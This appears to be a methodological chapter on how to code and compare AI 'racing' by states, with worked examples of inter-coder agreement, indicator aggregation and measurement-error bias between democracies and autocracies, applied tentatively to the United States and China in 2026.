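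Suppose a Chinese company finishes training a model on March 1, tests it for two weeks and files for approval on March 15. Regulators approve the model on June 15 and the company launches it the next day. An American company tests a similar model for six weeks after training and then releases it. The time from the end of training to release is 107 days for the Chinese company and 42 for the American one, so the Chinese company looks far more cautious even though it tested for only a third as long.

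Coders can reduce this problem by recording the filing and approval dates separately. They shouldn't automatically subtract the wait between them, because the company might have kept testing during it. The rules also don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, so the interval before internal use is easier to compare across countries. Coders now need to take the same care with American releases, since the government imposed a delay when it suspended Fable 5.

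When regimes are compared, the bias in release timing adds to the bias in the rollback count. Chinese companies have few published promises to break, and some of their models wait a long time for approval, so both measures make China look cautious for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. A researcher might easily mistake the agreement between the two measures for confirmation that China is cautious.

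Changes in registration can still provide good evidence. For example, regulators who normally take three months might approve a model in a week after an American competitor's launch. To show that the government had accepted more risk of catastrophe, the coder would also need to know whether the regulators had skipped any test of dangerous abilities.

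## Turning the indicators into one coded variable

The evidence consists of chip estimates, budget lines, broken pledges and release dates, many of them incomplete, but a regime comparison needs one entry for each state and year. The coder has to decide what each piece of evidence shows and then how to combine them, and either decision can change which regime appears to race more.

### From documents to codes

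The first step is to write a codebook that defines racing, gives the attribution rule and explains, with examples, what earns each score. *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller 2023) is a good model. In the MIE data, each threat, display or use of force has its own row, with separate fields for the start date, end date, type of act and level of hostility. Gibler and Miller enter −9 if they don't know the day. For deaths they give a minimum and a maximum, so the uncertainty stays visible when researchers add events together. They also ask users to report which version of the data they used.

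Their rule of leaving out an event if they can't establish its month would work badly for AI. Secretive governments' decisions are harder to date, so the rule would exclude more of them than of other governments' decisions. It's better to keep the event and enter its earliest and latest possible dates.

Their codebook also shows why filler values are dangerous. For most battles, nobody recorded which side fired first, so Gibler and Miller list the country with the lower identification number first. Brazil's number is 140 and Argentina's is 160, so Brazil comes first in all six battles of the La Plata War of 1851–52. Someone using these rows to check whether Argentina fought back would find that it never did, but only because of the numbering. They warn users about this. To avoid the same problem, an AI dataset needs a separate code for "cannot tell who moved first".

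Two coders should try out the codebook on ten or so events from outside the study. Hard cases will expose gaps, as they did for Palmer and colleagues, who then updated their manual. If a rule changes halfway through, the coders have to apply the new version to the earlier events too.

The next step is to gather sources in the local language. For China, these include regulators' notices, local budgets and company filings. Someone who reads only English summaries may mistake a draft rule for a final one or miss a city's subsidy. Munck, Møller and Skaaning, in *Conceptualization and Measurement*, recommend asking who created each source, when, where and why. They also suggest prioritizing accounts whose authors don't share the researcher's theory. The coder should log every place searched, because a zero is informative only if the search could have found something.

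Two people then code every event independently. They will usually know which country they are reading about, but they don't need to know the hypothesis or the regime labels. Munck and colleagues note that scores can depend on how many cases a coder handles and whether they work country by country or year by year, because earlier cases affect what seems normal. A coder who has just read forty American events may find a Chinese one mild. Shuffling the events reduces this problem.

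The coders should settle disagreements by a rule they wrote in advance. If one of them found a document that the other missed, both recode the event using that document. If they read the same document differently, a third person codes the event without seeing either answer. If all three give different answers ("yes", "no" and "cannot tell"), the event stays in the data, marked as disputed.

Each final code also gets a confidence grade. The grade might be high if the decision-makers' own documents support the code, medium if independent reports do, and low if the coder had to infer it. The grade should stay separate from the score, because combining them could make strong evidence of a small rollback look the same as weak evidence of a large one.

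Finally, the researcher publishes both coders' original answers, the settled codes, and at least one alternative version that decides the doubtful events the other way. A high correlation between versions doesn't show that they are equivalent. Munck and colleagues cite research in which leading democracy measures correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 but still weren't interchangeable.

### When coders disagree about closed states

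Suppose two coders read 50 candidate events and decide whether each shows racing. Both say yes to 18 and no to 20. Of the other 12, the first coder alone says yes to seven and the second alone says yes to five. They agree on 38 of 50 events, or 76 percent.

Some of that agreement could be luck. The first coder says yes to half the events and the second to 46 percent. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 23 percent of events (0.50 × 0.46) and no to 27 percent (0.50 × 0.54), so they would agree on 50 percent by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

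κ = (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often call a kappa of 0.52 moderate. With only 50 events, the estimate is also imprecise, and its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.76.

The overall figure can hide a much bigger problem. Suppose 30 of the events come from open states and 20 from closed ones.

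| | Open states | Closed states | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Both say no | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Only the second coder says yes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Agreement | 93 percent | 50 percent | 76 percent |
| Kappa | 0.87 | 0 | 0.52 |

For closed states, the coders agreed about as often as they would have by chance, so the rule for settling disputes determines which group appears to race more. If every disputed event is coded as not racing, 47 percent of the open states' events show racing, against 20 percent of the closed states'. If every disputed event is coded as racing, the figures are 53 and 70 percent. If disputes had been equally common in both groups, changing the rule would have moved both percentages by about the same amount.

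Researchers should therefore report kappa separately for each regime type, along with the counts, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is very common. For example, if two coders both answer no for 46 events, both answer yes for one, and disagree on three, they agree 94 percent of the time but their kappa is only 0.37.

More training helps if the coders understand the rules differently. If they disagree because the documents contain too little information, training may only teach them to guess the same way, which would raise kappa without making the codes more accurate.

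### Combining four indicators

Suppose the coders score two states from 0 to 3 on four indicators, where 3 is the strongest sign of racing.

| | Compute | Subsidy | Rollback | Hasty release | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| State B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| State B, if its rollback score is missing | 2 | 3 | ? | 1 | 2.0 |

State A appears to race more than State B. But if nobody could find out whether B had withdrawn any safeguards, its rollback score should be coded as missing, not zero. B's average is then 2.0 across the other three indicators, which eliminates the gap between the two states.

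That 2.0 isn't reliable either, because leaving out the missing score has the same effect as assuming it is 2. The true score could be anything from 0 to 3, so B's average lies between 1.5 and 2.25 and could be above or below A's. A dataset should store this range and use separate codes for "searched and found nothing", "cannot tell" and "had no safeguard to withdraw".

A yes/no threshold could instead code a state as racing when at least three indicators score 2 or more. On the same scores, A would count as racing and B would not. With B's rollback score missing, B would be coded "cannot tell". A threshold is easy to explain, but it discards the difference between a state that barely passes and one that scores 3 on everything. Munck and colleagues also object to treating an arbitrary point on a scale as the border between two categories. They prefer to define the difference in kind first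 and then add degrees.

In an average, a high score on one indicator can offset a low score on another. A state that scores 3 for compute, 3 for subsidy and 0 for both signs of lost caution averages 1.5, the same as B. But if those zeros are right, the state accepted no extra risk, so by definition it wasn't racing.

In *Exercises*, a collection of problems for students, Goertz (2022) points out a similar mismatch in V-Dem's work. V-Dem's researchers describe multiparty elections as indispensable to democracy, but suggest averaging scores for five kinds of democracy to get an overall score. Goertz argues that if an attribute is truly necessary, the scores should be multiplied, so that a zero on that attribute makes the whole score zero. Munck and the political scientist Jay Verkuilen complained in 2002 that compilers of democracy indices seldom justified how they combined their scores.

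A "weakest attribute" rule uses a state's lowest attribute score as its overall score. Like multiplication, it gives zero if any attribute is absent, but it penalizes uneven scores more. For example, a state with scores of 3, 3 and 1 barely meets one of the requirements, yet multiplication gives it 9 and gives a state with three 2s only 8. The weakest attribute rule gives them 1 and 2. This rule fits the definition of racing best because all three attributes are required.

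It should apply to the attributes, though, not to the four indicators. Goertz's textbook, *Social Science Concepts and Measurement*, explains that the logic can change between the levels of a concept. In his reading of Theda Skocpol's theory of social revolutions, a revolution requires both a peasant revolt and the breakdown of the state, but any of several things can cause the breakdown. Similarly, a government can speed up AI development with chips or with subsidies, and it doesn't need both.

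The coders can therefore take the higher of the compute and subsidy scores for speed, and the higher of the rollback and release scores for accepted risk. State A then gets 3 for speed and 2 for risk, and B gets 3 and 1. None of the four indicators covers the remaining attribute, the response to a rival, so the coders have to use documents to score it. If both states score 3 on it, A's racing score is 2 and B's is 1. If A's documents show that no rival influenced its decisions, A's racing score is 0, regardless of how many chips it bought. If B's rollback score is missing, B's racing score could be anywhere from 1 to 3.

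These rules magnify some errors. If coders take the higher of two scores, one false report can raise an attribute's score, and states that publish more give coders more chances to find a high score. Because the overall score is the lowest attribute score, a single mistaken zero makes it zero regardless of the other attributes. Coders should therefore require at least medium confidence before letting one indicator set an attribute's score, and should never enter a zero just because a search was difficult.

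### Inferring a hidden score

A latent-variable model treats the outcome as a hidden quantity and estimates it from several noisy indicators. For an indicator with only two values, such as whether a rollback is on record, a common form is

P(recorded rollback) = F(βθ − α)

Here θ is how careless the state really is, β is how closely the indicator follows that carelessness, and α is a threshold that makes a recorded rollback less likely as it rises. F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose two states are equally careless, with θ and β both equal to 1. If the threshold is 1 in the open state, the chance of a recorded rollback is 50 percent. If secrecy raises the threshold to 2 in the other state, the chance is 27 percent. A model that assumes one threshold for both will make the secretive state appear more careful.

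*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) dealt with a similar problem in data on torture, political killings and other abuses. Scores based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department showed almost no improvement in 35 years. Fariss argued that the monitors had started looking harder and counting more acts as abuse. For instance, the State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001.

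His model combined eight variables based on such reports with five based on records of mass killings and executions. He argued that these records were a more consistent baseline because their compilers update old entries. He let the thresholds for the eight report-based variables change from year to year and held the other five fixed. The resulting estimates showed that respect for human rights had improved on average since the late 1970s. The model also fitted the data better than one with fixed thresholds, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

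Fariss's model keeps a country-year when some indicators are missing and gives it a wider range of uncertainty, which is much better than entering zeros. But if a state hides its records because it is racing, the model will still underestimate how much it is racing, unless the model accounts for why the records are missing.

The method is less suitable for AI. Fariss let thresholds differ between years, but comparing regimes also requires letting them differ between open and closed states. To estimate that difference, researchers would need a list of AI events that they could detect equally well everywhere, and nobody has one. Fariss also had 9,267 country-years, whereas observing ten states for five years provides only 50.

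A latent-variable model also assumes that its indicators share an underlying cause, which doesn't fit the whole definition of racing. Munck and colleagues distinguish such indicators, which should rise and fall together, from attributes that jointly make up a concept and need not be correlated. The three attributes of racing are of the second kind, since a state can speed up without any rival. The model makes more sense within a single attribute, because growing carelessness could cause both rollbacks and hasty releases.

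### The United States and China in 2026

The same scale can be applied to the two leading AI states. In the table, 1 is a small change, 2 a substantial one and 3 a drastic one. Growth in computing power scores at most 1 if it could be ordinary business activity. For now, the scores include companies' actions.

| 2026 | United States | China | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 1 | Big companies' capital spending is growing by about 76 percent a year in the US and over 80 percent in China, but ordinary demand could explain both |
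| Subsidy | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | The known sums are mostly promises or come from earlier years |
| Rollback | 2 | Cannot tell | Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with narrower promises; the three Chinese developers had no such pledge |
| Hasty release | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | There are no comparable testing dates, and OpenAI's delays concern only one company |
| Response to a foreign rival | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Anthropic cited other developers, and the governments' reasons are unclear |

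The American rollback score would rise to 3 if Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges in 2026.

If we count the blanks as zeros, the four indicators average 0.75 for the United States and 0.25 for China. If we leave the blanks out, the averages are 1.5 and 1.0. The United States leads by half a point either way, and the whole lead comes from Anthropic's change of policy. Depending on the missing scores, the average could range from 0.75 to 2.25 for the United States and from 0.25 to 2.5 for China, so we can't rank the two countries on this evidence.

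The weakest attribute rule leaves the racing scores even more uncertain. Neither state has a score for its response to a foreign rival, so each could score anywhere from 0 to 3. If only acts ordered or funded by a government count, the filled cells also become blank, because companies made most of the investments and Anthropic changed its own policy.

The coder should look next for evidence about the foreign rival, because a well-supported zero on that attribute would determine the state's score whatever the other cells contain.

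### Onset, ongoing racing and intensity

The evidence so far isn't enough to assign either state an onset code, an ongoing code or an intensity score for 2026. A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of measure could matter. Suppose documents later show that the United States started racing in 2025 and continued in 2026 at an intensity of 2, while China started in 2026 at an intensity of 1.

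| Code for 2026 | United States | China | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset: did it start racing this year? | No, it had already started | Yes | China |
| Ongoing: was it racing this year? | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Intensity: how strongly, from 0 to 3? | 2 | 1 | United States |

Coding the onset of a race suits a claim about which leaders start races, as it did for nuclear weapons, but it depends on getting one date right. Coding whether a race is ongoing is less sensitive to that date, but it counts a race against a new government that inherited it. Coding intensity gives the most information but needs the strongest evidence, because coders who can't agree whether a closed state is racing at all are unlikely to agree whether it scores 1 or 2.

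It's sensible to fill in the ongoing code first and score intensity only for years coded yes. The coder can then read onset from the ongoing code, as long as the year before a yes is a clear no. If China's code for 2025 is "cannot tell", a yes in 2026 might be a start or a continuation, so onset for 2026 has to stay blank. Closed states will have more such years, so a study of onsets will lose more of their cases.

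## Testing whether measurement error produces the regime difference

A wrong yes or no is harder to notice than a blank cell because it looks just like a correct answer. If wrong answers are more common under one type of regime than another, statisticians call the problem differential measurement error.

### What coders record and what happened

Coders can miss a year in which a state raced, or they can record racing in a year when it didn't. Sensitivity is the share of racing years that they catch. Specificity is the share of other years that they correctly leave out. If a group of states races in a share p of its years, the share that coders will record is, on average,

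observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the racing years that coders caught, and the second covers the quiet years that they flagged by mistake.

Suppose open and closed states both race in 10 percent of their years. Suppose also that coders never record racing that didn't happen, but catch 90 percent of racing years in open states and only 50 percent in closed ones. They will then record racing in 9 percent of open states' years and 5 percent of closed states' years. Open states will appear to race 1.8 times as often, although the true rates are equal.

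Now suppose coders also raise false alarms, and raise more of them about closed states because they distrust secretive governments. Specificity is 0.98 for open states and 0.90 for closed ones. The table covers 1,000 country-years in each group.

| | Open states | Closed states |
|---|---|---|
| Racing years | 100 | 100 |
| Racing years that coders catch | 90 | 50 |
| Quiet years that coders flag by mistake | 18 | 90 |
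| Total recorded as racing | 108 (10.8 percent) | 140 (14 percent) |

Closed states now appear to race more. Most of the racing years recorded for them are mistakes, because there are nine quiet years for every racing year and even a modest false-alarm rate mislabels many quiet years as racing.

A researcher who knew the error rates could undo the damage by rearranging the formula:

p = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

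This gives (0.108 − 0.02) / 0.88 for open states and (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.40 for closed states. Both equal 0.10, the true rate.

Researchers rarely know the error rates. Measuring them requires a set of years for which the truth is already known, and for secret programs that may take decades of opened archives. Guessing the rates is risky. If the researcher guesses that specificity in closed states is 0.95, the corrected rate is 20 percent instead of 10. A guess of 0.86 gives zero, and a guess of 0.85 gives a negative rate, which is impossible.

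The correction also multiplies any random error by 2.5, because it divides by 0.40. With 50 country-years from closed states, the usual margin of error around a rate of 14 percent grows from about 10 percentage points either way to about 24.

Differences in detection also grow when coders combine several attributes. Under the weakest-attribute rule, coders have to find all three attributes of racing. Suppose they find each one 80 percent of the time in open states and 60 percent of the time in closed ones, and that their misses are unrelated. They will then find all three 51 percent of the time in open states and 22 percent of the time in closed ones. The rule does reduce false alarms, because a coder would have to wrongly find every attribute that is absent.

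### Racing that nobody records

Democracies tend to publish more official data than autocracies, and a free press reports some of what the data leaves out. For an event to enter a dataset based on news reports, somebody outside the organization has to learn of it, a news outlet has to report it, and a coder has to find the report. If the chances of these steps in an open state are 98, 95 and 97 percent, coders catch about 90 percent of events. If partial censorship in a closed state lowers the chances to 75, 75 and 90 percent, coders catch about half.

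Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* uses declassified files to compare what American, British and West German intelligence agencies believed about the nuclear programs of India and Argentina. In 1978 Argentina's military government started work on a secret uranium enrichment plant, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. British assessments in 1979 and 1980 didn't mention it. The CIA claimed in 1985 to have known about the plant since 1981, but its earlier assessments hadn't mentioned it either. According to a former Argentine official, an American attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and his hosts took him on a camouflaged tour. The president announced the plant in November 1983, so a coder who relied on public sources would have missed it for about five years.

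Outsiders can also miss things in an open state. India was a democracy that didn't hide its nuclear facilities, yet American and British intelligence gave no warning of its 1974 nuclear test. They had assumed that India wouldn't use plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, even though India had openly said that a peaceful explosion wouldn't violate its agreements. An American review found that the few reports pointing to a test had received little attention. A coder who trusts an AI company's published promises, or has too many documents to read, could make the same mistakes.

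Coverage also varies by indicator. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered about the same share of AI supercomputer capacity in China as in other countries, so secrecy that hides a cancelled safety test may not hide a large data centre.

Researchers can roughly estimate how many events they have missed by compiling two lists separately. Suppose that for a closed state, a search of the press finds eight events and a search of procurement notices finds six, with two events on both lists. The press search caught two of the six procurement events, or a third. If it also caught a third of all events, there were 24, and the 12 different events on the two lists are half of them.

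This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that the lists are independent. If journalists get their stories from procurement notices, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate of missing events will be too low. It will also be too low if some events leave no trace in either source, which might happen when an order is given by telephone. The result is therefore best treated as an upper limit on sensitivity, especially for closed states.

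### Official figures that look too good

A government that does publish figures may have changed them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official GDP with satellite measurements of light at night to find out whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, had already developed a way to use night lights to supplement official growth figures, which are unreliable in many poor countries.

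A growing economy usually produces more light at night, and a statistics office can't easily fake it. If the same increase in light comes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies, exaggeration is a plausible reason. Martinez found this pattern and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. An autocracy whose economy really grew by 4 percent would report about 5.4 percent.

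This test works only if the relation between night lights and real output is similar in both groups, though the lights don't have to measure GDP accurately. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, reports that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization and electrification can't explain the gap. The gap is also larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as when growth is low or an election is approaching. This timing makes exaggeration a more convincing explanation, since a technical difference in lighting wouldn't vary with the timing of elections.

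The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research suggests that governments of all kinds want to overstate growth, but that checks and balances make this harder in strong democracies. In its extreme example of what can happen without those checks, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because of the results. Democracies also over-report growth. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used night lights to study democracies and found that over-reporting came before increases in support for the government. Martinez's comparison probably doesn't capture exaggeration common to both types of regime.

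When coders use a threshold, exaggerated growth figures can lead them to record a speed-up that didn't happen. Suppose a state's computing power grows by 60 percent, but the state reports 81 percent, exaggerating by the same proportion as in Martinez's estimate. If coders count growth above 75 percent as a speed-up, they will wrongly record one.

Governments' motives for misreporting are less consistent for AI than for GDP. A government that wants investors may exaggerate the size of its data centres, one that fears trade complaints may hide its subsidies, and one that fears tighter export controls may understate its chip supply. For each official figure, the coder should note whether the government would benefit from a higher or a lower number.

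### False alarms in nuclear intelligence

Coders may also suspect some states more than others. Governments have long faced this problem when judging who wants nuclear weapons, and historians can now check many of their judgements. Miller (2021) scored close to 200 American assessments made between 1957 and 1966 and found that almost 80 percent were correct, though the early ones were much less accurate. The counts below are calculated from percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

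| American assessments | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted proliferation, correctly | 14 | 43 |
| Predicted proliferation, wrongly | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted restraint, correctly | 7 | 92 |
| Predicted restraint, wrongly | 4 | 13 |
| Sensitivity | 78 percent | 77 percent |
| Specificity | 28 percent | 92 percent |

Sensitivity barely changed. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from their early failures. The assessments aren't independent, since 40 of them concern just West Germany and Japan, and many are forecasts, which are harder to get right than judgements about the past. Still, figures for both kinds of error are rare, and these show that specificity can change greatly within a few years.

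In the 1950s, the seven countries that American analysts wrongly suspected at least twice were all democracies: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. When Miller controlled for other factors, false alarms were not significantly more common for strong autocracies. Analysts were right about strong autocracies roughly 11 percentage points more often than about countries that were neither strongly democratic nor strongly autocratic, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.1).

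The mistaken belief in Iraq's nuclear program before 2003 does not by itself show that analysts are harder on dictators, because they can overestimate nuclear threats in general. In Koch's *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery places Iraq in a decades-old pattern of American overestimates. In the 1950s, American analysts were mostly assessing rich countries that could build a bomb, and many of those were democracies.

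Perceived rivalry seems to have affected analysts' estimates more than regime type did. Bollfrass found that clear overestimates were a minority, and that they were more likely when analysts expected an arms race. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, American analysts estimated that India was more likely than not to decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, and that it could have about a dozen by 1970. By Bollfrass's account, India didn't decide on an arsenal until 1989. The same preoccupation with China later led analysts to underestimate India. They thought it was unlikely to act without a new Chinese or Pakistani threat, so they missed its preparations for the 1974 test.

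This is a particular danger for AI, because responding to a rival is part of the definition of racing. Coders who already believe that the United States and China are in a race will easily interpret each country's decisions as responses to the other. That would inflate the scores of one democracy and one autocracy, so it might not bias a comparison between the two. But it would make both seem to race more than France or the United Arab Emirates, which have no equally obvious rival.

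Finding more documents may not solve the problem. Bollfrass concludes that better information helped analysts describe nuclear facilities, but more intelligence about intentions didn't reliably improve their judgements. He also thinks Argentina probably never intended to build nuclear weapons, though he acknowledges historians still disagree. If he is right, every year in which Singh and Way or Jo and Gartzke record Argentina as pursuing nuclear weapons is a false positive. Two datasets can agree because their compilers drew the same mistaken inference from the same secret plant.

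### Experts who share an outlook

A study that asks experts to judge which states are racing depends on what those experts already believe. A dispute about democracy scores shows how hard it is to tell whether such beliefs distort the answers. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng noticed that the widely reported decline of democracy in the past decade appears mainly in scores that rely on expert judgement. More factual indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, had hardly changed. Little and Meng suggested that gloomy news coverage might have made experts stricter.

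V-Dem's statistical model adjusts scores for experts who are consistently harsher or more lenient than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, accept in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter together. They tested for such a shift and found no evidence of one. They also argue that supposedly factual indicators require hidden judgements and miss the subtler ways in which elected leaders weaken democracy. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, similarly attributes the disagreement to the choice of indicators.

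In their response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng welcomed these tests but said that none directly examined the kind of bias they had proposed. They also pointed to a finding by Knutsen and colleagues that how much experts disagree on highly subjective questions varies with a country's level of democracy. This means that the reliability of expert scores differs between democracies and autocracies, though it doesn't prove that experts are biased for or against autocracies.

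*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about global democracy before rating the democratic trend in their own country, and the others answered it afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group rated their country's trend 0.04 lower than the second, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. As a comparison, the experts were also asked whether restaurants in their country had improved. The first group's ratings were 0.08 lower on that question, a significant difference.

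Marquardt and colleagues interpret this as evidence that experts can keep gloom about the world from affecting their judgments of their own subject, even when it affects their judgments of restaurants. They may be right, but the 95 percent interval for democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Moving a question is also a weak treatment compared with the years of bad news that all the experts had already read. The experiment makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

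Experts on AI could share a belief that autocrats are reckless, or that American companies are. This would bias their ratings in the same direction, so a high kappa would not reveal the bias. One safeguard is to ask experts only for facts, such as whether a regulator waived a test. Geddes and colleagues ask only for facts, and V-Dem moves closer to this by asking about narrow topics like election violence instead of democracy as a whole.

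### Evidence that governments don't control

Researchers can adapt the night-lights method to AI by using data on electricity use, chip shipments and satellite images of data centres. They could compare reported growth in computing power with growth in the data centres' electrical capacity. If each extra gigawatt goes with much more reported computing power in closed states than in open ones, closed states may be exaggerating.

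This test works only if the relation between electricity use and computing power is similar in both groups, and export controls can make it differ. If a country replaces Nvidia chips with less efficient domestic ones, its electricity use will grow faster than its computing power even if it reports both honestly. The researcher should check which chips the sites use before treating a mismatch as evidence of dishonesty. Data on chip shipments come from the seller's records, which the buyer's government can't edit, but these records miss smuggled chips.

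Physical evidence is also of little use in working out why a state acted. Miller notes that the Corona satellites' photographs of India's nuclear facilities did little to help American analysts judge whether India would build a bomb. Corona also doesn't explain why estimates improved in the early 1960s, because it mostly photographed countries other than the ones for which they improved. Pictures of a data centre's cooling towers would likewise reveal little about a state's motives.

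### Splitting the data and changing the rules

If missed cases produce a difference between regimes, that difference should shrink where the records are good. It's better to test this by splitting the data by type of decision. A purchase of American chips that needs an American licence leaves a record in Washington whatever the buyer's government publishes, while an internal safety review may leave no record. Splitting by country won't help much, because most well-documented states are democracies.

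Suppose a third of each group's decisions leave such a foreign record, and coders find racing at these rates:

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a foreign record | 18 percent | 18 percent |
| Other decisions | 21 percent | 6 percent |
| All decisions | 20 percent | 10 percent |

The whole difference between regimes comes from decisions that autocracies can hide, so missed cases are a likely explanation. Another possible explanation is that autocrats avoid foreign partners when they intend to race, which would make the well-documented decisions less likely than usual to involve racing. Separating hideable from well-documented decisions can therefore raise serious doubts about a finding, but it can't show on its own whether measurement error produced it.

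The researcher should also recode the data under rival rules. Montgomery and Sagan complained that researchers on nuclear proliferation seldom did this enough. When Miller checked American analysts' judgments against a different list of nuclear programs, his estimate of how often they were right fell from about 78 percent to 75 percent.

For AI, a researcher might use two ways of settling disputed codes, four cut-offs for attributing companies' acts to states, and three sets of regime labels. The study should then report all 24 versions of the result. If democracies race more in 13 versions and less in 11, the coding rules determine the answer. Agreement across all 24 is more reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an error common to every version, such as omitting a program that no source mentions.

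### How unequal detection would have to be

A researcher who doesn't know the error rates can still calculate how large they would have to be to account for the whole difference between regimes. Suppose that coders record racing in 24 of 100 country-years for democracies and 12 of 100 for personalist autocracies. If they raise no false alarms and catch 90 percent of racing years in democracies, the true rate for democracies is 24/0.9, or about 27 percent. Autocracies would have the same true rate if coders caught only 45 percent of their racing years, since 45 percent of 27 is about 12.

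With false alarms, the general formula is

s₂ = f₂ + (o₂ − f₂)(s₁ − f₁) / (o₁ − f₁)

Here o is the observed rate, s is sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity). Democracies are group 1 and autocracies are group 2. The result, s₂, is the sensitivity in autocracies at which the difference disappears.

| False alarms in democracies | False alarms in autocracies | Sensitivity in autocracies that erases the difference |
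|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 36 percent |
| 2 percent | 8 percent | 24 percent |
| 8 percent | 2 percent | 53 percent |

The researcher then has to judge whether such a figure is plausible. American intelligence agencies had spies and, later, satellites, but still missed almost a quarter of the cases in Miller's data. Coders with only public documents could easily miss half of an autocracy's racing years, so this twofold difference would be weak evidence that democracies race more. A fivefold difference would be much harder to dismiss, because with no false alarms it would disappear only if coders caught 18 percent or less of those years.

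Missed cases in autocracies can't explain the opposite finding, but false alarms could. If coders recorded 24 racing years for personalist autocracies and 12 for democracies, finding more hidden programs in the autocracies would only widen the gap. Assume again that coders catch 90 percent of democracies' racing years and record no false ones. If they also caught 90 percent of the autocracies' racing years, false alarms in 14 percent of the autocracies' quiet years would erase the difference. If they caught only half, the false-alarm rate would have to be 20 percent. American analysts had a false-alarm rate of 72 percent in 1957–58 and 8 percent in 1960–66, so the finding would hold at the later rate but not at the earlier one.

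Much smaller errors can make a result statistically insignificant. A standard test that treats the years as independent gives a p-value of 0.027 for 24 racing years against 12. If coders found two more racing years in the group with 12, the p-value would rise to 0.07.

Errors also tend to span consecutive years, because one wrong belief about a program affects every year of it. The doubtful Iraqi entries in Jo and Gartzke's data cover eleven years. A single mistake of that length among the 24 years for personalist autocracies would leave 13 against 12. Before relying on percentages, the researcher should therefore count how many separate programs would have to be miscoded to produce the difference.

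### The likely direction of each bias

In the table, "up" means that an indicator probably makes a group look more inclined to race than it is, and "down" means the opposite. Three of the four indicators push democracies up, so the errors alone would lead a study that used only those three to find that democracies race more.

There is much less evidence on how the two kinds of autocracy differ, because most research compares democracies with autocracies in general. Officials who fear an unchecked ruler may inflate their figures more, as the fate of the Soviet census officials suggests, but nobody has tested this for AI. China is the best-documented autocracy in the AI data, and evidence about it belongs in the column that matches its regime label.

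| Indicator | Democracies | Personalist autocracies | Institutionalized autocracies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Up: totals include ordinary business and foreign customers | Down under export controls; up if officials exaggerate | Down under export controls; up if coders count planned sites | Medium for democracies, low for autocracies |
| Subsidy | Down: private money pays for much of the work | Unclear: the state pays for more, but may hide it | Probably up: the state pays for more and publishes some of it | Medium for democracies, low for autocracies |
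| Rollback | Up: there are more published promises to break | Down: there are few published promises | Down, but less so where draft rules are public | Fairly high for democracies, medium for autocracies |
| Hasty release | Up: release dates are public and staff talk to the press | Down: shortened tests stay secret | Down: waiting for approval can look like testing | Medium for democracies and China, low elsewhere |
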